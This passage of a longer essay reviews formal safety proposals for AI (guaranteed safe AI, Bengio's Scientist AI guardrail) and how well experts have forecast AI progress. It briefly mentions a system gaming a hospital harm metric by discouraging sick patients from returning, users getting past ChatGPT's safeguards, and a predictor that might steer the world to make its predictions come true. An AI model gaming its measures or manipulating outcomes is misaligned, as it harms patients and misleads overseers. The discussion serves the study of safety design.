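### Why law, medicine and advice are different

A specification for a whole job is much harder to write than a limit on doses. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

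Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but a system that optimises for that measure may improve its score without reducing harm. For example, if a hospital counts advice as harmful when the patient returns within 30 days, a system could score better by discouraging sick people from coming back.

Legal rules often mix exact terms with vague ones. Suppose a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, minus the reasonable cost of cleaning. A program can count the days, but "reasonable" depends on the state of the flat, local prices and what a judge would accept. A legislature may choose a vague word deliberately because it can't foresee every case.

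d'Avila Garcez suggests a rule that an AI system's decisions must not depend on a person's race or gender, and thinks that such built-in rules could even offer an alternative to regulation. But a lender could prove that its program never reads an applicant's race while the program uses postcodes, which can reveal much the same thing. Someone would still have to decide which uses of a postcode are fair.

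A logic checker also needs the facts of each case, and errors can enter those facts before it applies any rules. If an LLM reads "no known allergy to penicillin" in a patient's notes but records an allergy, the checker will correctly apply its rules to the false record and rule out penicillin for a patient who could safely take it.

Partial checks can still save a lot of work. A program can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation matches the judgment, which would catch many of the invented references that LLMs produce. A lawyer still has to read the case to confirm that it supports the argument.

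### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees about software to cover its effects on the world. They argue that tests alone can't establish safety, because testers may miss a failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For the paracetamol program, the world model would describe what else patients take and how their bodies respond. The specification might limit the chance of liver damage to one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the program meets this limit if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety it would provide:

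| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for a person to read and check |

Learned world models such as V-JEPA 2 are near the weak end, because people can't read their assumptions in the weights.

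The guarantee can only be as good as the world model. If the model might be wrong at each step, the guarantee weakens with each additional step, by the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument about LLMs. The system may perform much better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

Critics often object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out a complicated, catastrophic plan would need an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This last reply is weaker than the others, because people might not be able to read the AI's model, and hospitals also need to prevent many harms that require no elaborate plan.

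Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. To avoid having to predict it, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for every action a person might take. But this can make the system useless. For instance, a car that had to be safe even if any pedestrian jumped in front of it could hardly drive down a busy street.

Critics object that nobody can write the specification. Proponents reply that most approaches to AI safety need one, and that specifying the whole system may be easier than specifying each part. For example, a carmaker can define a collision even if it can't define perfect recognition of every object. Proponents also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. This is plausible, but someone still has to decide which specification is right in those cases.

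Progress since 2024 has been fastest on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the expert work of writing proofs, and the proofs of 2026 support that expectation. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled plans to fund specialised AI for this work because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the skills needed. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

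Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan, that ARIA now considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to require such guarantees for powerful AI. The programme is concentrating first on cybersecurity, where software has clearer specifications. In an earlier American programme, seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But seL4 is conventional software, so its success doesn't show that anyone can verify an AI system that gives medical advice. Even verified software can fail if the computer doesn't behave as the proof assumes, and attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

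As AI writes more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann says people need to audit carefully. A hospital with a perfect verifier might employ fewer people to check individual prescriptions, but it would need experts to examine the rules and notice when they no longer fit its patients.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI system that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training LLMs to imitate human writing and then to win people's approval can give the models unintended goals. The paper proposes an alternative, the Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that a statement is true.

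Before training, software would separate facts from claims. The sentence "Garlic cures colds" would become "This website claimed in 2019 that garlic cures colds", which is true whether or not garlic works. The system would then consider "garlic cures colds" as one possible explanation for the claim. Another might be that the website sells garlic. This could reduce the guessing that causes many hallucinations, because an ideal predictor would give a stranger's possible birthdays similar probabilities instead of naming one.

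The predictor would also serve as a guardrail for its own answers and for other AI systems. It would act as the world model, and people would describe in ordinary language the harm to avoid. Separate code would compare the risk of that harm with and without the answer, and block the answer if it raised the risk too much.

The difference is measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. An increase from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, while one from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that caused the first increase and allow one that caused the second, although each adds one harmful outcome per 100 cases. The designers would therefore have to consider the existing risk when choosing the threshold.

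Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of harm beyond a set limit. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

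The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which a random predictor would almost never give. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. These arguments are reasonable, but they can't replace measurements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by the nonprofit developing the system, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

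One objection is that a predictor might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would learn only from a fixed set of data, and that developers would not choose between versions based on what happened after release. The second condition would be hard for a company to meet, because if it dropped a version whose results customers disliked, it would be selecting predictors by their effects.

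Another objection is that the predictor's answers might not reflect what it has learned internally. Bengio and colleagues would make it express its reasoning as statements whose probabilities must be consistent with each other. They concede that it could still have beliefs it can't put into words. They also leave open how to define harm, and say that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve AI alignment by itself.

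For a hospital or bank, the biggest limitation is that the theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A Scientist AI could underestimate a drug's risk to a patient because few similar patients had taken it, and the guardrail would then allow advice to take it. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor.

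Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do but haven't supplied a finished algorithm. LawZero's published work on the Scientist AI is mostly conceptual and theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

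## How well experts have predicted AI progress

None of the designs described so far is ready to replace LLMs, so anyone who believes one soon will be is making a forecast. Experts have made forecasts about AI for decades, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check how accurate they were. Progress in language and mathematics often came sooner than experts expected, while progress in the physical world often came later. Very few experts forecast when a new kind of AI would work reliably.

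### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field. Twenty-four experienced researchers led the report, and 475 people answered its survey. Of the respondents, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

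About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students, according to AAAI (2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other "embodied" AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a special interest in AGI.

The question was whether present methods are enough, not whether or when a replacement will arrive. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because they think an LLM only needs a better memory or because they think researchers should abandon neural networks. "Unlikely" is also vague, since one respondent might mean a 30% chance and another a 3% chance.

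The survey also asked about factuality, which means getting a system to avoid false statements. For improving it, 73% of respondents rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, slightly more than the 70% who said the same of external fact-checking tools. Optimists can cite the 73% as support for looking for a new design, but around 60% of respondents disagreed that researchers would soon solve factuality or the broader problem of trustworthiness.

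The forecast about factuality has held up so far, although nobody can score it exactly because "soon" has no date. In *AAAI presidential panel*, Smith (2026) introduced a July discussion in which three researchers were to explain why preventing false outputs from LLMs "remains AI's toughest problem".

### Dates for human-level AI

Other surveys have asked for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on surveys in 2022 and 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace had run a similar survey in 2016. All three asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

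| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the two later surveys, each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reached 50%. Individual answers varied widely.

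The date by which AI researchers predicted high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two, but researchers from the added venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably explains much of it.

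The gap between the last two columns is harder to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than that for high-level machine intelligence, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of obstacles to automation.

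A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. In 2023 the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 17 years by the first method and in 34 years by the second. Both surveys mixed the two methods, so the wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Grace and colleagues point out that experts in AI research may lack skill in forecasting.

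### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared 32 of these forecasts with events up to June 2023. The 2016 panel did well. It expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside its 90% confidence intervals.

The 2022 panel answered the same questions much less accurately. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the panel expected and none arrived later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Some had happened before the survey. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

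| Milestone | Date expected in 2016 | Date expected in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
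| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Alexander's explanation is that experts tend to say a task is the same number of years away whenever they are asked. Suppose a forecaster always says that a fairly hard task is six years away. In 2016 they predict 2022, and in 2022 they predict 2028. If AI does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the forecaster knew no less the second time. Between the two surveys, the expected dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years.

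The 2016 panel's success may therefore have been partly luck. Its record has also worsened since Alexander checked it. The last row of the table is based on events after his article, such as OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem in May 2026, and shows that the 2016 forecast was off by about 40 years.

Professional forecasters made similar mistakes over a much shorter period. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest to predict the best scores AI would achieve on four tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. On a test of recognising actions in videos, their forecast was only about two points too low.

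The fourth test, the only one of robustness, measured how well a system could recognise images that someone had altered slightly to fool it. The forecasters expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%, so progress was slower than they expected. A single image test is weak evidence, but it fits the later finding by Rabanser and colleagues that accuracy improved faster than reliability. Someone could have underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics and still have overestimated how quickly it would become reliable.

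### Why agreement between forecasts proves little

Forecasters of human-level AI have a much longer record, and a worse one. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

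Forecasting websites and detailed models haven't settled when advanced AI will arrive. Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions, asks them when a modest form of general AI will arrive. Alexander reports that their estimate fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell again in 2022 after two papers that mostly confirmed what people already believed. Ajeya Cotra of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy built a model based on the cost of computing power, and her estimate moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years.

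Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models for RAND, and found that all three had moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence. But forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts, so a striking new AI system can shift all three at once. The agreement would be stronger evidence if some of the methods had a record of dating AGI correctly, but Sarma and colleagues say the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check calibration.

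They also found that different definitions cause only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. These people are more confident about some inputs, such as the growth of computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware. But a forecaster could predict that growth correctly and still be wrong about what the extra computing power would achieve.

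A poor record does not justify moving all forecasts earlier or all of them later. Alexander warns that people who expect AGI late tend to blame early forecasts on hype, while people who expect it early blame late forecasts on a failure of imagination. Forecasters know about both biases and have often tried to allow for them. In 2023 he estimated, with a wide margin for error, that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive between 2033 and 2063. That range is of little use for short-term decisions, such as how many people a bank should hire next year.

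### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more precise forecasts from a panel known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which includes 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, along with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

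In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, and *Wave 2* (2025) reports their answers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. The last row of the table comes from Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, who explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

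| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most optimistic quarter of experts | Not given | 50% or more | 81% or more |
| Least optimistic quarter of experts | Not given | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the most classical and compelling of the seven problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The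 proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

Whether the optimists have won depends on the question's terms. It resolves as "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

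The terms don't mention the prize, so a supportive statement from the institute is arguably enough. Mayland read them more strictly. He assumed the institute would count a problem as solved only under its own rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute has said that formal verification alone doesn't meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof.

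On the strict reading, a paper published in early 2027 could not qualify before early 2029. The 2027 question would then resolve as "no", and Mayland's 2% forecast would earn an excellent score even though the proof appeared more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no". The institute took more than seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, and the same delay would push recognition of the new proof to 2034.

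The forecasts for 2040 are a better guide to what people believed about AI, because 15 years is ample time for the procedure. If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", someone who forecast 81% will have given the outcome 2.7 times the probability that someone who forecast 30% did. That favours the optimists, but it is one event, and someone who gives many things a 30% chance should expect about three in ten of them to happen.

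The panellists' reasons are more informative than their scores. Many who gave low probabilities argued that only "entirely new architectures", not LLMs, could do the necessary creative work, and several mentioned neurosymbolic systems. Most who gave high probabilities expected gradual improvements to LLMs to be enough, especially with human collaborators and tools such as Lean. The Riemann proof came about in very much that way. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI can fairly point to Lean's role, but Lean had existed for years, and the new ideas came from Alpöge and an LLM.

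Some panellists relied on statements by prominent people. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Others cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January that his company was close to solving one of them, within about a year and a half. Press reports later identified that problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. OpenAI has since published a proof that anyone can check in Lean, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Hassabis was more accurate about AI's abilities than the institute's president, although a rival company published the proof.

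A similar question on Metaculus (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's work with Claude wouldn't count because he guided it, so a proof that makes a forecaster right on one website can leave the question open on another.

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark that doesn't depend on the Clay Institute. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030. When they made that forecast, AI systems solved fewer than 10% of the much harder problems in Tier 4. A year later, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4.

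### Errors in both directions

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of people expecting too much. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024, according to the estimate LEAP gave its panel.

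LEAP's median expert expected that share to reach 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, mainly because he assumed the share would double each year. Three doublings of 0.27% give about 2.2% in 2027, and six give about 17% in 2030. He thought other forecasters had paid too little attention to manufacturing and to the need to satisfy regulators in one city after another, which can keep a technology that works well from reaching many people for years.

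Driving is also a closer comparison for reliability than mathematics, because a crash can't be undone, while a mathematician can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts. Early demonstrations showed that cars could drive themselves most of the time, and companies then spent many years reducing the remaining failures.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A hospital that followed his advice would have run short of radiologists long before AI could replace them.

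Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared and three years before LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the article also said that deep learning suited tasks where rough results were good enough and mistakes did little harm. Agents still often fail on repeated attempts at a task, which suggests that this claim has held up better than the title.

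### Company researchers and academics

People who run AI companies generally expect faster progress than academics do. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei's view that AGI "could come as early as 2026" and contrasted it with the AAAI survey. It also quoted LeCun as saying that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Both statements are hard to prove wrong, because Amodei's gives no probability and LeCun could say of any success that its developers had done more than scale up.

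Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. Optimists who expect AI to invent its own successor soon are relying on a view more common inside the companies.

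LEAP's results suggest a narrower divide. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel rejected company leaders' predictions that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. But they found no systematic difference between the panel's computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry professionals, who included technical staff at leading AI companies. The leaders may be more optimistic than many people in their own industry, although 25 interviews and a panel with a few dozen industry members can't establish how large the difference is.

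The divide has several possible explanations, and they don't all favor the same side. Company researchers can see models that the public can't, which should help them forecast the next year or two. But their employers need investors to believe that the technology will advance quickly, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it. Academics have less at stake financially but often learn about a new capability only when a company announces it. Progress in mathematics in 2026 was closer to the companies' forecasts, but that is weak evidence of how soon AI will work reliably in a hospital.

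### Which questions forecasters can answer

Forecasters do best when a question names an event, a date and a way of deciding the answer. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. One was whether Google or DeepMind would release a way for programmers to use one of its language models before April. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability only from how often it has happened before. If an event has occurred in none of the past eight years, the rule gives it a chance of (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%, in the next year.

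Metaculus did much better than the rule, but its advantage was smaller on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points). The AI questions may have been harder. Steinhardt's contest showed that when a field is moving quickly, forecasts can be far off even on a precise question about the next ten months.

The question "When will something better replace LLMs?" is too vague to answer as it stands. Forecasters would first have to agree on whether a looped transformer counts as a replacement, how much of the market the new system must win and who decides. They could instead ask whether a model that doesn't write one token at a time will have the top score on FrontierMath at the end of 2028. That question has a clear answer, but it covers only kinds of design that somebody has already thought of. It could also miss a new kind of AI that is excellent at something FrontierMath doesn't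 test.

Respondents to the 2016 survey correctly expected that AI would write a good history essay in 2023. They answered a year before researchers published the transformer, the design that made this possible, and none of the survey's 32 milestones mentioned a design. People can sometimes predict when AI will gain an ability without knowing what will produce it, even if, as some philosophers argue, nobody can describe an invention before making it.

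For a hospital or bank, the useful milestone would be a system that fails rarely enough at a particular job to work without checks. LEAP's closest question was how many of its experts would still call certain weaknesses of AI serious in 2030. The answer will measure the experts' opinion of AI in general, but a hospital would still need to know how often the system fails on the hospital's own prescriptions.

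## Why breakthroughs are hard to date and what base rates can say

A breakthrough in AI would be hard to date even with better surveys. Much of the difficulty is that nobody can fully describe an invention until someone has thought of it. People can still estimate rough odds for the next breakthrough from how long earlier ideas lasted. One such calculation gives a successor to the transformer a 25% chance of appearing within three years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81 years.

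### Predicting an invention in full means making it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the problem in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so the prediction fails.

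Karl Popper had made a broader argument in the 1950s against historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his reasoning. New knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because if people could know today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper also offered a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof is right, an AI system that does research cannot forecast its own discoveries either.

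Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only by definition, because he counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is sound, since logic alone can't establish that big discoveries lie ahead. It makes little difference to the debate about LLMs, though, because people who expect a new kind of AI already assume that somebody will discover something.

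People can predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Someone today can likewise predict an AI system that misstates one dose in a million without any idea of its design, and could turn out to be right.

A system's mistakes depend a good deal on its design. Engineers can examine JEPA and find that it may lose track of a robot's arm, but people counting on an unknown successor have no design to examine, so they can't say which errors it would make.

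Popper accepted that scientists can make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper*, he thought they could turn these into firm long-range forecasts only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions, but AI research does not meet them.

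MacIntyre also thought some forecasting was possible. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of the book, lists statistical regularities among the things that make life predictable, even when nobody can explain them. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what they will contain. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate how often new paradigms appear without being able to describe the next one.

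### Atomic energy, flight and the transformer

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was judging the method he knew, firing particles at atoms, which used far more energy than it released because most of the particles missed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would keep itself going.

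Szilard knew what the right element had to do but not which element did it. Nobody knew until chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. The next year Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned the American government about atomic bombs. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that even then he could not have said the first test was six years away.

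Rutherford's mistake is a warning to sceptics that even a good argument that known methods will fail is little evidence about methods nobody has thought of. Optimists also have reason for caution, since Szilard had the central idea of the chain reaction and still had to wait five years for an unplanned discovery.

Inventors can misjudge even their own work. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Another version of the story, which appears in If Anyone Builds It, says a thousand years. The brothers flew in December 1903. About ten weeks earlier, the New York Times had suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

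*If Anyone Builds It* calls for urgent action on AI, and the failed forecasts it collects are all by people who expected too little progress. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) gives an example of the opposite mistake. He quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

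"Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer in full in 2017, but few people foresaw what would come of it. The paper tested the design mainly on translating English into German and French. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who worked with language models at the time, thought they were fun toys with no practical use. He was fairly certain that training a network to predict the next token would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He kept his low opinion of the models even after GPT-3 came out, and now says he was wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, recalls dropping out of an AI doctorate in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad.

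Don Norman, who writes about design, argues in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that nobody, not even the inventor, can foresee the long-term effects of a successful invention. If he is right, the successor to LLMs may already be described in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

Forecasters can at least watch for the conditions that make an invention possible. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) collects cases in which several people had the same idea independently. Four observers discovered sunspots in 1611, a few years after the telescope appeared, and Kelly names five inventors of the electric telegraph. Once the tools exist, an idea may be hard to miss. But his list shows this only for the inventions on it, since a collection of shared discoveries leaves out ideas that only one person had.

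Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, decades before anyone had the fast chips and large datasets that deep learning needs. *Timing Technology* concludes that funders should back a variety of ideas and retry old failures when conditions look right. It also concludes that technological forecasting is useful to society but useless to individuals, which suggests that a single hospital would gain little from it.

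### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander tries to put odds on the next paradigm. He argues that even if LLMs can't become AGI, the new paradigm that AGI needs could arrive soon, so skeptics of LLMs can't conclude that AGI must be far away.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer an idea has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long one another's careers would last. If a paradigm is *a* years old, the rule gives

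chance that it lasts more than *t* further years = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

chance of a successor within *t* years = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to be any moment in the paradigm's life. There is then a 25% chance that the paradigm is in the last quarter of its life, with at most a third of its present age left. Transformers are nine years old, so a successor has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old.

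| Chance that a successor has arrived | Successor to transformers | Successor to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures, and the others follow from the same formula. The transformer column fits LeCun's view that the field went wrong with LLMs but that some other form of deep learning may work. The deep learning column is closer to the view of Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with something else.

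Alexander focuses on the early dates because he wants people to take AGI seriously now. For an organisation deciding how many checkers to employ, the late dates matter just as much. The same assumptions that give a 25% chance of a successor by 2029 also give a 25% chance that none appears before 2053. The average wait is not useful here because it is infinite under this formula. Very long waits are unlikely, but they are long enough to raise the average without limit.

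Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same odds. After nine years without a successor, it puts the chance of one within the next *t* years at *t*/(10 + *t*), or 23% for three years. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because both rules use only the fact that transformers have lasted nine years.

### How much depends on the starting date

Alexander lists other landmarks on the road to today's LLMs. Each gives a different forecast if it marks the size of the change that people are waiting for:

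| Landmark | Age in 2026 | Chance of a comparable change within 3 years | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 2028 |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 years | 43% | 2030 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 2042 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 2085 |

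Alexander would accept this spread, because his main question is how new the paradigm has to be. For reliability, that depends on the type of error. Written reasoning was enough to fix letter counting in DeepSeek's models, but nobody knows how large a change would stop agents from failing at tasks they have completed before.

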